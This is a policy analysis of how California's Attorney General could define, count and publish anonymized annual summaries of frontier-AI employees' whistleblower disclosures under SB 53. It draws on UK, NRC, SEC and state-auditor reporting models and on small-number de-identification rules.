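According to an Assembly Budget Committee agenda, the department expects the consultants to cost $250,000. The agenda lists hourly rates of $500 to $1,000 or more for expert witnesses in social media cases. At those rates, $250,000 would buy 250 to 500 hours, some of which would go to enforcement cases. The remaining hours should be enough to assess a handful of disclosures but not to retest a frontier model.

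An in-house team would cost more. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 69, a separate bill on AI expertise within the department, reported an estimate of 28 positions and $7 million a year. That sum included the cost of outside consultants to advise the department's AI staff.

Consultants may also have conflicts of interest, because the field is small. Three contributors to the Carnegie report by Ziosi and others have since moved, one each to Anthropic, OpenAI and OES. A consultant might have worked for the company accused in a disclosure, or might recognize the employee from the details. The office should check for such connections before sharing a file, and could often send the consultant only the technical question.

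### What "reviewed" should mean

Suppose a reviewer reads the researcher's disclosure in March 2027, concludes in May that it describes a possible violation, and finishes an investigation in September 2028. If reading or assessing a disclosure counts as reviewing it, hers belongs in the annual report due in January 2028. If a review requires a finding, her disclosure first appears in the January 2029 report, 22 months after she called.

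The definition also changes the total. If the office received 12 qualifying disclosures in 2027, read them all, finished assessing nine and reached findings on four, its total for the year could be 12, nine or four. Requiring a finding would also lead an understaffed office to report fewer disclosures, and readers could mistake its backlog for better behavior by companies.

The statutes' wording suggests that a review need not end in a finding. The hotline law refers calls for "review and possible investigation," so a review can end without an investigation. SB 53 requires OES to review every incident report from a developer, and lawmakers probably did not intend a full investigation of each one.

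It is harder to choose whether "reviewed" should mean read or assessed. The hotline law's phrase "initial review" suggests that even a first look counts as review. However, the annual report must contain aggregated information, and staff can't sort disclosures by subject or by the duty involved until someone has assessed them. The better test is therefore whether a reviewer has decided that the disclosure would show a catastrophic danger or a violation if its facts were true, and has recorded why.

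Each disclosure should count once, in the year when staff finish that assessment. If investigators later find evidence to support the researcher's main allegation, the next annual report can list the result without counting her disclosure again. A disclosure that the office assesses and then refers elsewhere should also count.

### What to record at intake

An anonymous caller may never call again, so staff should use the first contact to record the facts the office will need for its annual report. They should add later dates and the outcome as the review proceeds.

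| Field | What to record | Use in the annual report |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | When the event happened, and when staff received, assessed and closed the disclosure | Places it in the right year and reveals delays |
| Route | Hotline, letter, lawyer or another agency | Separates direct from forwarded disclosures |
| Covered status | Confirmed, probable or unknown, with the reason | Lets the office apply the same test every year |
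| Employer | Large or smaller frontier developer, with the name in a separate restricted file | Shows whether civil penalties are possible |
| Subject | Danger, violation or both, and the type of harm | Separates the two grounds for a disclosure |
| Provision | The duty at issue, such as following the framework or reporting an incident | Shows which duties come up repeatedly |
| Internal history | Whether the employee told the company first, when, and how it responded | Shows whether companies act on warnings |
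| Related disclosures | One event number for all disclosures about the same event | Separates the number of disclosures from the number of events |
| Retaliation | Whether the employee alleges or fears it | Helps explain a low total |
| Outcome | Open, referred, unsubstantiated, substantiated, or corrected by the company | Shows what followed |

Suppose the researcher's colleague calls in April about the same release. The office now has two disclosures about one event. Without an event number, a release that prompted five calls would look like five separate problems. Staff should compare dates, models and allegations before assigning the number, since two employees may describe the same event differently or use the same words for two similar events.

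The researcher's internal reporting history matters because SB 53 requires large frontier developers to have an internal channel for disclosures. If she used it in December and received monthly updates in January and February that reported no progress, the office would have a dated record of the company's response. If she never used it, staff could ask why, though SB 53 doesn't require her to go to the company first.

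### What raises or lowers the number

The required notices should raise the number of disclosures, since employees can't use rights they don't know about. A written notice that each person must acknowledge probably works better than a poster. But employers don't have to explain the annual report in either one, and employees who don't know that the state publishes totals have one less reason to come forward.

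Fear of retaliation lowers the number of disclosures. The Institute for Law & AI considers the state's penalty for retaliation, at most $10,000 per violation, far too small to deter a large frontier developer. That is 0.002% of the $500 million revenue threshold for a large developer, and one-hundredth of the $1 million cap on SB 53's other penalties. In August 2025, the Assembly Appropriations Committee noted that the bill didn't clearly specify who would enforce the whistleblower protections.

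The stronger deterrent is a lawsuit by the employee. The employee must first prove that the disclosure more likely than not contributed to retaliation, such as a dismissal. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. If the employee wins, a court can order the company to pay their reasonable legal fees. For a highly paid researcher, damages could far exceed the state's penalty.

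An employee can also ask for an injunction before the case is over. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. When deciding on temporary relief, it must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other covered employees. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. These provisions are unusually favorable to employees, but the company can still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct, and an anonymous caller who sues will generally have to reveal that she made the disclosure. The institute adds that SB 53 doesn't protect family members, which matters in the Bay Area, where both spouses often work in the AI industry.

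A company's internal reporting channel could raise or lower the number of disclosures the state receives. A large frontier developer must let covered employees raise concerns anonymously, send them monthly updates on its investigation and response, and share the concerns and updates at least quarterly with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee accuses. An employee may never report to the state if the directors fix the problem, but monthly updates showing that nothing is happening may lead the employee to do so.

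An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but SB 53's protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause to believe that there is a danger or a violation. The institute warns that an employee who meets only the good-faith standard would have no claim under the retaliation provision if the company discovered who they were. Some employees may therefore prefer the state's hotline, and others may stay silent.

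Companies have a reason to share more with their staff, too, because an employee who knows that the company has already reported an incident to OES has less reason to tell the Attorney General that it wasn't reported. The exclusion of lawful federal activity also lowers the number of disclosures. Luskin illustrates how broad this exclusion is with the atomic tests in Nevada, which were lawful but caused deaths and lasting harm to health.

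### How many developers and employees

In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI could publicly identify only two frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and it counted only OpenAI as large. Affiliates' revenue also counts toward whether a developer is large, so a developer can become large if a bigger company buys it.

Anthropic is probably now a frontier developer, and a large one given its revenue. In "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier", Anthropic (December 2026) wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. "Most" suggests that at least one used more, and one is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer. Other leading developers, such as Google and Meta, may also qualify.

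Two developers are publicly confirmed to meet the threshold, a third likely does, and two to six is a reasonable estimate of the total. That number may not rise as AI improves, because better training methods can produce more capable models with less computing power. The California Department of Technology, which accepted public comments on the threshold until June 1, 2026, must consider whether outsiders can verify who meets it.

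SB 53 doesn't require companies to report how many covered employees they have. A narrow reading of "covered employee" might include 50 people at each company, all on catastrophic-risk teams, while a broad reading that adds security and other safety staff might include 500. These figures are assumptions and include only staff whose employment is governed by California law.

The yearly disclosure rate is even less certain, because SB 53's protections are less than a year old. Rates from ordinary company hotlines would be a poor substitute, since those lines also receive complaints about pay, harassment and expenses, and the calls usually stay inside the company. The table assumes that between one in 1,000 and one in 50 covered employees contacts the Attorney General each year. Each result is the number of developers times the covered staff per developer times the yearly rate.

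| Covered employees | 1 in 1,000 discloses | 1 in 200 discloses | 1 in 50 discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (two developers with 50 each) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 600 (four developers with 150 each) | 0.6 | 3 | 12 |
| 3,000 (six developers with 500 each) | 3 | 15 | 60 |

The results range from one disclosure every ten years to 60 a year because people outside the companies know little about the inputs. A total in single digits seems most likely for the first few years. The largest figures assume a broad definition, more developers than the public can confirm, and a high disclosure rate among employees who have well-paid jobs to lose. The total in the annual report could be lower if staff don't finish assessing every disclosure in time.

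Annual totals would vary even if the underlying rate were stable. If three disclosures are expected each year and employees decide independently, about one year in 20 would have none. But employees talk to one another, so one disputed release could prompt several disclosures in a month, followed by none for a year.

If the department's consultants did nothing but review disclosures, they could spend 83 to 167 hours on each of three disclosures, or four to eight hours on each of 60. With 60, many reviews would probably have to rely on what lawyers and analysts can check from documents.

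## Choosing what to publish, with other agencies' reports as models

After staff assess a year's disclosures, the Attorney General must decide how much to tell lawmakers. SB 53 requires only "anonymized and aggregated information", so the office could publish just a total. It could also report what the disclosures were about, which duties companies allegedly broke, the results of its reviews and proposals for new laws. Each added detail would tell lawmakers more, but it would also give a company more clues about who came forward. Several agencies publish yearly figures on whistleblowers, and their experience helps show which details are worth the risk.

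### Four existing models

The United Kingdom has the closest legal model. British law names certain public bodies as "prescribed persons", which workers can approach with a concern instead of going to their employer. Since April 2017, each of these bodies has had to publish a yearly report on the disclosures it receives. The Bank of England's *Prescribed Persons (Reports on Disclosures of Information) Regulations 2017* (2026), which covers the year to March 2026, lists the required contents:

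- the number of workers' disclosures that the body reasonably believes qualify under whistleblowing law and fall within its remit
- the number on which it decided to take further action
- a summary of that action, and of how the disclosures affected its work
- an explanation of its functions and objectives

The body has six months from the end of the period to publish its report. The report may not include anything that would identify the worker, the employer or anyone else a disclosure concerns.

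These rules apply to bodies that receive very different numbers of disclosures. HMRC, the tax authority, reported 11,646 for the year to March 2025. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, received 1,375 the following year, according to its *Prescribed Persons Annual Report 2025/26* (2026). The National Crime Agency's *Prescribed person reporting 2025-26* (2026) covers six, about as many as California can expect.

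The National Crime Agency still broke down its six disclosures by subject and by outcome. Four concerned money laundering, one bribery and corruption, and one terrorist financing. It referred five to other bodies and closed one for lack of information. It didn't combine the two breakdowns, so readers can't tell which subject the closed disclosure concerned. But the six could have come from workers almost anywhere in the British economy. California's disclosures will come from perhaps two to six companies, so similar breakdowns would reveal much more.

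The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and other users of radioactive material, goes furthest in naming companies and sites. An internal rule, Management Directive 8.8, requires a yearly analysis of trends for the agency's Executive Director for Operations. The *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024 covers "allegations", which are unverified claims of impropriety or inadequacy from plant workers, members of the public and the NRC's own staff. The NRC's *Allegations Annual Reports* page lists editions back to 1999.

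Congress requires the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to report on its whistleblower program, which pays people whose information leads to successful enforcement. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) includes a detailed account of its award fund, as the law requires, but not the number of tips that led to an investigation. The SEC issued its next edition on November 16, 2026, reporting 65 awards totaling more than $158 million. Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, called that edition "thin on details". Smoak writes for a law firm that represents whistleblowers and so has an interest in fuller information about awards.

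The California Whistleblower Protection Act authorizes the State Auditor to publish cases in which investigators have substantiated waste or misconduct by state agencies. The California State Auditor's *Investigations of Improper Activities by State Agencies and Employees* (2025) describes five such cases at length, naming the agencies but not the people. The auditor can also send nonpublic reports to agency heads, the Attorney General and the Legislature.

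| | UK prescribed persons | NRC | SEC | California State Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Regulations that list the contents | Internal directive | Federal statute | State law that permits reports but doesn't require them |
| Volume | 6 to 11,646 disclosures in the four reports above | 261 allegations in 2024 | About 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025 | 2,636 cases in 22 months |
| Employers named | No | Yes, for reactors and fuel facilities | No | Yes |
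| Small numbers | Bodies publish them without the employer's name | No figures for vendors or most small companies | Rarely an issue at this volume | Selected cases only, with no individuals named |
| Judgment of usefulness | Each body describes the effect on its own work | The agency calls its program effective | An outside lawyer's blog found little detail | Agencies must report what they corrected |

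None of these judgments comes from an independent evaluation. The auditor's best-documented result also came from an investigation rather than from publication, although the auditor publishes cases partly to deter other agencies. The Employment Development Department had paid $4.6 million in fees for unused phones and other devices, and it canceled service on 2,825 of them after the auditor began investigating but before publication.

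The NRC has better evidence that the counts themselves are useful. Its staff compare the number of allegations from people at each reactor site with the national median, which was three in 2024, and allow for the size of the workforce. They look more closely at a site with two reactors, or 800 to 1,000 people, if its count is more than three times the median. Two sites crossed their thresholds that year. Saint Lucie in Florida went from four allegations to 20, and Quad Cities in Illinois went from three to 11.

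At Saint Lucie, a team interviewed about 75 people in the operations department and concluded that senior managers' behavior had made most operators unwilling to raise nuclear safety concerns with their superiors. At Quad Cities, inspectors spoke with 179 people and found that workers felt free to raise concerns. So the count was a good reason to investigate but didn't predict what investigators would find.

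California can't copy the NRC's tables, because a frontier developer may have only 50 to 500 covered employees. The NRC publishes no figures for vendors or for most small companies that handle radioactive materials, because an employer with few workers and few allegations could more easily work out who complained. It is less careful in another table, which lists a single allegation at each of several named sites without an operating reactor, including Kewaunee and Big Rock Point.

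### What each kind of information adds and risks

#### Totals

A total shows lawmakers whether employees are using the channel, but not why the number changed. The FCA presented the 22% rise in its total in 2025–26 as a sign of continued public trust. More misconduct at financial firms would also have raised the number.

Totals also depend on counting rules. The SEC noted that two people sent about 12,000 of its 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025. Without that note, readers would greatly overestimate how many people came forward. California's numbers will be far smaller, so one person who reports repeatedly could distort them even more. This is a reason to publish the number of separate events next to the number of disclosures.

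The Bank of England explains its exclusions well. It counted 257 of the 271 disclosures it assessed. Of the other 14, two concerned firms it doesn't regulate, five raised matters outside its remit, and seven came from people who didn't meet the definition of a whistleblower or didn't see themselves as one. A similar note in California's report would show how many people contacted the Attorney General about frontier AI but fell outside the definition of a covered employee. Lawmakers narrowed that definition in September 2025 and have no other official way to learn the effect of the change.

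Agencies' totals can also overlap. Of the Bank's 257 disclosures, 241 had also reached the FCA, so adding the two regulators' figures would count most of the Bank's cases twice. California should say how many disclosures arrived through another agency.

The Attorney General's office should also publish how many disclosures it received and how many are still waiting for review, so that readers can spot a backlog. SB 53 requires information only about reviewed disclosures, but its exclusions would not normally prevent the office from publishing a count of unreviewed ones.

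#### Subjects

Sorting disclosures into categories shows which risks worry employees. The obvious categories come from SB 53. A disclosure can concern a danger, a violation or both, and dangers can be divided into the act's three kinds of catastrophic risk.

The categories need to stay the same from year to year. The FCA changed its own in January 2026 and had to publish two lists of its ten most common allegations, one for the nine months before the change and one for the three months after. Grouping can also change which category is largest. In the NRC's 2024 figures, discrimination against workers who raise concerns was the largest category, but wrongdoing (deliberate or careless violations) was larger once staff combined it with related categories such as falsification.

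The Attorney General's staff should categorize the disclosures, because an employee may not know how SB 53 classifies a problem. The SEC instead publishes the categories that whistleblowers choose, so its two largest in fiscal 2025, market manipulation at 28% and offering fraud at 27%, reflect how people saw their own cases. The Attorney General's office must also state whether it is counting disclosures or allegations. The FCA's 1,375 reports contained 4,375 allegations, about three each.

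Publishing the subject of a disclosure can reveal who made it. If one disclosure in a year concerns a model escaping human control, a company that recently had such a scare will suspect the few people who knew about it. A detailed category could also alert attackers to a weakness, such as poor protection of model weights, so the exclusions for cybersecurity and public safety would rule out publishing it.

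#### Duties allegedly broken

Knowing which duty a disclosure concerns will often help lawmakers more than knowing its subject, because the duty points to a part of the statute they can change. Repeated claims that companies skipped promised tests would suggest that the state needs a better way to check compliance with frameworks. Repeated claims that companies hid incidents would suggest a problem with the reports to OES.

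Readers may mistake an allegation for a proven violation, so the table should separate the two. A narrow category can also expose a whistleblower, just as a narrow subject can. If the annual report lists one alleged failure to report an incident, a developer that concealed an incident will know that someone disclosed it. Three broad categories would reduce the risk: public documents and statements, compliance with the framework, and reports to OES.

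The office should also count disclosures that mention retaliation, since discrimination was the NRC's largest single category and fear of speaking up its third largest. Complaints solely about retaliation fall outside the annual report, but a disclosure that describes both a skipped test and a threat of dismissal qualifies.

#### Share substantiated

Lawmakers can see from this figure how often a review supported the employee's main allegation. The NRC reports that from 2020 through 2024 it substantiated, on average, about 22% of concerns about reactors and 47% of those about other uses of radioactive material. The 2024 rates were lower, at 18% and 39%, but provisional. By the end of April 2025, the agency hadn't substantiated any of the 2024 discrimination concerns, and most of those that warranted investigation were still open.

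A low substantiation rate doesn't mean that employees were wrong. The only allegation in 2024 that Quad Cities discouraged workers from raising concerns was anonymous and too vague to evaluate. Many of California's callers will probably be anonymous too. The annual report should therefore separate allegations that the evidence contradicted from those that lacked enough information, and it should update old cases as staff close them. With three disclosures, it should give counts instead of percentages, because "33% substantiated" would make one case look like a trend.

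The State Auditor avoids the question of rates by publishing only a selection of its substantiated cases. Of its 2,636 cases, 1,955 lacked enough information or were awaiting a preliminary review, and staff investigated or followed up on 72. Five detailed findings may deter other agencies, but they don't show how common the problems are. The Attorney General can't be as selective, because SB 53 calls for information about all the reviewed disclosures.

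#### Action taken

The Institute for Law & AI considers it unclear what consequences employees' disclosures will have. A table of results would answer that, provided the office defines its terms. The FCA closed 1,252 cases in 2025–26 and sorted them as follows:

| Result | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Significant action, such as enforcement or restricting a firm's permissions | 59 | 5% |
| Lesser action, such as a visit or a request for information | 464 | 37% |
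| Informed the FCA's work, with no direct action | 662 | 53% |
| Recorded for future reference only | 43 | 3% |
| Other, including duplicates and matters outside its remit | 24 | 2% |

The first two rows describe actions the regulator took. The third is harder to interpret, because a case that "informed" its work may have changed a lot or almost nothing. The National Crime Agency reported "further action" on five of its six disclosures, but this meant passing them to other bodies, and it didn't report how they responded. The Bank of England was more candid: 17 of its 257 disclosures helped supervisors manage a potential risk, 94 provided intelligence that it couldn't yet act on, 57 were of low value, and 89 were still under assessment.

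California's report should name concrete actions, such as a request for documents, a correction by the company, a referral or a lawsuit. It should also have a row for dangers that broke no law and that the office had no clear power to act on. If employees keep reporting such dangers, lawmakers will learn about a gap in the law that they could not see from figures on lawsuits.

The main risk is alerting a company to an open investigation. The office can avoid this by giving results only for closed reviews and combining all the open ones in a single line.

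#### Time taken

Delays show whether the department has enough staff. The FCA received 1,375 reports and closed 1,252 cases, so its backlog probably grew. The year before, it closed 511 more cases than that because it was clearing old ones. These figures don't show how long a typical whistleblower waited.

The Attorney General could report how many reviews took less than three months, three to 12 months, and more than 12 months. These broad ranges are safer than exact durations, which might let a company match a disclosure to a particular meeting or release. Publishing review times could also tempt staff to close difficult cases early.

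#### Summaries of cases

A short account of a real case can tell readers more than a table. The Bank of England included three in its report. In one, a whistleblower said that a firm had artificially inflated its profits on new business and that senior managers were complicit. The Bank then focused its supervision on the firm's governance and spoke confidentially with the firm and its external auditors. The account doesn't name the firm, which is one of about 1,300 that the Bank's Prudential Regulation Authority supervises.

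In California the same passage would point to one of a few companies. It would also describe a single disclosure, but SB 53 calls for aggregated information. It would be safer to describe a problem that several employees at more than one company have raised, without details specific to any one of them.

The SEC describes individual cases without names, but does so after enforcement has succeeded and refers readers to its published award orders. If the Attorney General sues a developer, the annual report could describe the lawsuit from public court documents. The report shouldn't reveal that a disclosure prompted the case unless the employee agrees, because the company would then know to look for a source.

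Reports that omit names can still leave people recognizable. The State Auditor's findings drew press coverage again in October 2026. *Managers at California agency caught teleworking from other states, audit finds* (Leathley, 2026) described two managers at the State Controller's Office, and *‘High-ranking’ officer illegally snooped on officials with California police network* (Duara, 2026) described an official who had misused a police database. Colleagues may well know who they are. Being recognized would be a more serious risk for a researcher who had reported misconduct than for these people, who were accused of it.

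#### Recommendations to the Legislature

SB 53 neither asks the Attorney General for recommendations nor forbids them. The California State Auditor makes recommendations in its cases, and it requires audited agencies to report their progress after 60 days, six months and one year. An agency that hasn't carried out a recommendation after a year must explain why to the auditor and the Legislature. Because lawmakers are harder to hold to account, CBS News' *California's Unfinished Business* tracks audit recommendations that they have left unresolved.

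A recommendation is particularly useful when the underlying cases are confidential, since the office can explain what it thinks the figures mean. But lawmakers would have to take the advice largely on trust, and the Attorney General may favor wider powers for the office. The strongest recommendations would concern facts the office can publish, such as the number of people it turned away because they weren't covered employees.

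### New York, Illinois and the European Union

California has no obvious model in other AI laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, but doesn't list yearly summaries of employees' disclosures among those shared features. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that neither New York's RAISE Act nor the Illinois law requires such summaries.

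The EU has a looser requirement. Article 27 of its whistleblowing directive requires member states to send the European Commission yearly statistics on the reports their authorities receive, the resulting investigations and the outcomes, if the figures are available centrally. The AI Office, the Commission body that oversees the largest AI models, opened its own whistleblower channel in November 2025 but has no known comparable duty to publish a summary.

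For now, lawmakers will probably have no similar figures from elsewhere to compare with California's. If other governments later adopt the same reporting duty, they may copy California's categories, which is another reason to choose them carefully.

### Two model contents pages

Following either model would require a cutoff date. British bodies have six months to write their reports, and the SEC took about six weeks after its fiscal year ended in 2026. SB 53 gives the Attorney General no such period, so to file on January 1, the office would have to stop counting earlier, perhaps on November 30, and leave disclosures reviewed in December for the next edition. No disclosures would be left out, since each edition covers those reviewed "since the preceding report".

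#### A minimal annual report

1. The legal authority, and the period covered
2. The rules for counting: who is a covered employee, and what "reviewed" means
3. The number of disclosures reviewed
4. A statement of whether the office withheld anything under SB 53's exclusions

This would fit on one page and arguably satisfy the text. Items 2 and 4 aren't mandatory, but the total would be almost impossible to interpret without them.

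The main reason to publish only a single number is to protect whistleblowers. A company would learn little from it, and the office can add detail in later years but can't take back a detail that exposed someone. Preparing the page would also take little time away from reviews. But lawmakers couldn't tell whether five disclosures were warnings about weapons or complaints about missing paperwork.

#### A fuller annual report

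| Part | Contents | How it stays within SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Method | Period, counting rules and any changes since the last edition | Describes no disclosure |
| 2. Volume | Disclosures received, reviewed, waiting and excluded, with reasons, and the number of separate events | Gives totals only |
| 3. Subjects | Danger, violation or both, and the broad type of harm | Merges or withholds small categories |
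| 4. Duties | Public documents and statements, compliance with the framework, reports to OES | Labels allegations as unproven |
| 5. Results | Closed reviews by finding and action, including dangers that broke no law, and updates on earlier years | Puts open reviews in one line |
| 6. Time | Reviews that took under three months, three to 12 months, or longer | Gives no dates |
| 7. Speaking up | How many employees told their company first, and how many described retaliation | Names no employer |
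| 8. Common problems | Issues that several disclosures share | Never describes a single disclosure |
| 9. Advice | Gaps in the law that the office has noticed | Draws on the published parts |
| 10. Omissions | Which parts are incomplete and which exclusion applies | Gives a reason only where that is safe |

The fuller version serves the law's purpose of gathering evidence better than a bare total would. If staff record the right facts when a disclosure arrives, most of the extra work would already be done. The National Crime Agency's report shows that an agency with only six disclosures can explain their subjects and results in a couple of pages.

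In a year with one or two disclosures, most of the table would be empty. Parts 1, 2 and 10 could still appear, although the figures in part 2 might need rounding. Part 9 could appear too, if it concerned people the office had to exclude. The office should still adopt the fuller contents page in its first edition, mark the parts it can't fill and give the reason. Lawmakers would learn more from an explained blank than from a missing heading, and nobody would have to redesign the report when the number of disclosures grows.

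## Protecting identities when there are few disclosures

SB 53 requires the Attorney General to protect employees' confidentiality. Leaving names out of the annual report is not enough, because the subject of a disclosure, its date or the route the employee used to report can identify someone just as well if few people fit the description.

The employer is the most likely to connect a disclosure to the person who made it, because it knows who worked on which model and who objected to what. In *Anonymity*, a guide for journalists adapted from one by the Government Accountability Project, Gold cites a 2011 survey showing that more than 95% of whistleblowers first try to solve the problem internally. By the time they go outside the organization, "their fingerprints are already on the information". Even someone who never complained can be identifiable if only a few jobs give access to the details.

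The directors of large frontier developers see what employees submit through the internal channel, so they can also compare those submissions with the annual report. Submissions can be anonymous, but the directors will still know which problems employees have raised and roughly when. If the annual report describes one of those problems, they may conclude that someone has taken it to the state.

Software makes the search faster. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, OpenAI's security team feeds news articles about internal matters into a version of ChatGPT that can read company documents and employees' Slack and email messages. The tool suggests possible sources by finding where the information appeared and who had access. The account comes from one person who spoke to The Information, a technology news outlet, and it's unclear whether OpenAI has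 caught anyone this way. A developer could analyze a paragraph of the annual report the same way.

The ban on retaliation is only a partial remedy. Gold points out that employees who sue must show that the employer knew about their whistleblowing, and a company that identifies a source from the annual report may leave little evidence that it did.

### The anonymity set

*Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013) defines an anonymity set as a group of people whom a particular observer can't tell apart because they share the same attributes. The size of the set depends on what that observer already knows.

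Suppose a developer has 40 covered employees, and three of them have told managers that the company failed to report a critical safety incident to OES. One of the three then calls the Attorney General. The table shows how each added detail would help the company identify the caller.

| What the annual report reveals | Whom the company would suspect | Chance for each suspect |
|---|---|---|
| The office reviewed one disclosure | All 40, and staff at other developers | At most 2.5% |
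| The disclosure alleged an unreported incident | The three who complained | About 33% |
| The employee had first complained to a director | The only one of the three who did so | 100% |

The drop from 40 to three assumes that the caller complained internally first. If the 95% figure held at this company, managers would put the chance of being the caller at about 32% for each of the three and just over 0.1% for each of the other 37, so the three would still be the obvious suspects. A newspaper reader who saw the same annual report would not know who had complained, so a sentence that doesn't identify the employee to the public can still do so to a manager.

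The company could also be wrong. If another developer had hidden an incident too, the disclosure might have come from someone there, and the company could suspect all three employees even though none of them had called the state.

A higher count isn't always safer. The State of Oregon's *Guidelines for Reporting Small Numbers to Protect Confidentiality* (2015) emphasize the size of the group behind a figure, and note that identification is certain only when the figure covers everyone in an identifiable group. If a company knows of three complainants and all three called the Attorney General, reporting "three disclosures about unreported incidents" could expose all of them, whereas "one disclosure" would have left the company guessing among three people.

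### California's thresholds and the standard protections

California already has a detailed standard for publishing small numbers, the *Data De-Identification Guidelines* (2025) from its Health and Human Services Agency (CalHHS). The guidelines cover CalHHS departments, so they don't bind the Attorney General, but they address a similar problem. Under them, a department with a legal duty to publish must still protect identities unless the law expressly requires it to publish personal characteristics.

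#### Minimum cell sizes

CalHHS requires a closer look at any cell (a single figure in a table) that represents fewer than 11 people or comes from a population of fewer than 20,000. The federal agency that runs Medicare also uses a minimum of 11, and other minimums that CalHHS found range from 3 to 40. The 20,000 figure comes from federal health-privacy rules, which allow a patient's record to include the first three digits of a ZIP code if at least that many people live in the area.

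The annual report would fail the population test every year because the industry probably has between 100 and 3,000 covered employees. Even 60 disclosures in a year would therefore require the closer review.

For that step, CalHHS suggests a points system. Staff may release a table that scores 12 or less without further changes, and must normally mask one that scores 13 or more. The system wasn't designed for whistleblowers, but the office could borrow it:

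| Published figures | Count under 11 | Population of 4,000 or fewer | One-year period | Other adjustments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A total of 5 to 10 | 7 | 7 | 0 | −5 | 9 |
| A total of 3 or 4 | 7 | 7 | 0 | −3 | 11 |
| A total of 1 or 2 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Any of these totals, divided among four subjects | 7 | 7 | 0 | +4 | 18 |

Under this scoring, the office could publish a total of three or more but not a breakdown by subject. If a company already knows one of two whistleblowers, perhaps because she has sued, a count of two reveals that there is another. A count of three leaves some doubt, but two people who pooled their knowledge could still single out the third, so CalHHS also uses a cutoff of five.

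The guidelines set a stricter rule for some groups, including crime victims and people with serious mental illness. Staff must hide every count from 1 to 10 for these groups, whatever the score, because police records and news reports make their members easier to identify. An employer's records also make whistleblowers easier to identify, so the stricter rule is the closer analogy.

#### Suppressing a second cell

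Hiding one figure doesn't protect identities if a reader can recover it by subtraction. If an annual report lists 14 disclosures in total, including 12 about safety frameworks, and hides the only other category, the hidden figure must be two. CalHHS therefore requires staff to hide at least two figures in every affected row and column.

Labels that show why each figure is hidden can undo this protection. In one of the agency's examples, two hidden figures add up to 12. If the table marks one as too small to publish and the other as hidden only to protect the first, the first must be below 11 and the second at least 11, so they must be 1 and 11. Using the same symbol for both avoids the problem.

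CalHHS also requires staff to hide another figure if the hidden ones add up to less than 11. With only six disclosures, the hidden figures can never add up to 11, so staff must hide the entire breakdown. Percentages would reveal the same counts, since 17% of six is one.

#### Number bands

A band replaces an exact figure with a range, such as "1 to 5". But if four subjects each show "1 to 5" and the published total is four, each must have exactly one disclosure. A band that starts at zero is safer, because readers can't tell whether anyone raised the subject.

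#### Merged categories

Staff can combine small categories into a larger one. They can also publish one table of subjects and another of results, which reveals much less than a single table showing the result for each subject. The office should set the categories before it sees the year's figures. Otherwise, a company that knows the rules could infer that any subject with its own row had enough disclosures to pass the threshold.

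#### Pooling several years

CalHHS's points system subtracts three points for figures that cover two to four years and five points for figures that cover five years. With six disclosures a year, pooling two years would give a total of 12, above the minimum of 11. With three a year, reaching that total would take four years. The first annual report has no earlier years to pool.

Pooling several years of disclosures hides the year of each one, but it adds few possible sources because most employees stay from one year to the next. If only three employees ever complained about an incident, the company can still trace a four-year figure to them.

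#### Delayed publication

The office can't hold back the yearly total for long, because each annual report must cover disclosures reviewed since the last one. But SB 53 sets no minimum level of detail, so the office could publish the breakdown by subject a year or two later. By then the employee may have left, or more colleagues may have learned about the problem. The company would still have its emails and access logs, though, and lawmakers would be working with old information.

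#### Random noise

Some statistical agencies add a small amount of random noise to their counts to hide whether a particular person is included. This works well for large counts. Changing the UK Financial Conduct Authority's count of 1,375 reports by two, for example, wouldn't change anyone's conclusions. But to hide one person, the noise has to be about as large as that person's contribution, so it would be about as large as a count of one. A single disclosure could appear as three or as none, and lawmakers couldn't tell whether a rise from two to four was real.

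### Comparing two yearly reports

Two safe tables can be unsafe together. Suppose the office pools its figures from the start of 2026 and publishes only counts of at least three:

| Period covered | All disclosures | About unreported incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 and 2027 | 7 | 3 |
| 2026 to 2028 | 9 | 4 |
| Difference: 2028 alone | 2 | 1 |

Every published figure passes the threshold, but a reader can work out by subtraction that exactly one employee reported a hidden incident in 2028. Periods that don't overlap prevent this. The office could publish a total every year but break it down by subject only for 2026 to 2028, 2029 to 2031 and so on.

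Updates to old cases can also reveal identities. If one case moves from "open" to "substantiated" between two editions, a company that handed over records in that period may realize the case is about it. Staff can reduce this risk by reporting the results of old and new cases together.

Readers can also subtract figures in the office's other public statements from those in the annual report. If an official tells a budget hearing that the office received four disclosures by the end of June, and the annual report later gives a total of five, readers can work out that one arrived in the second half of the year. Staff should therefore check each new figure against everything the office has already said in public.

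### Six disclosures, three developers and four subjects

The table below is an invented example of the office's private record for one year. Developer C is the company with 40 covered employees, three of whom complained about an unreported incident.

| | Help with weapons | Loss of control | Skipped tests | Unreported incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
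| Developer B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Developer C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

Replacing the companies' names with letters doesn't make the table safe. Developer C knows that it hid an incident, so it would recognize its own row and suspect the three employees.

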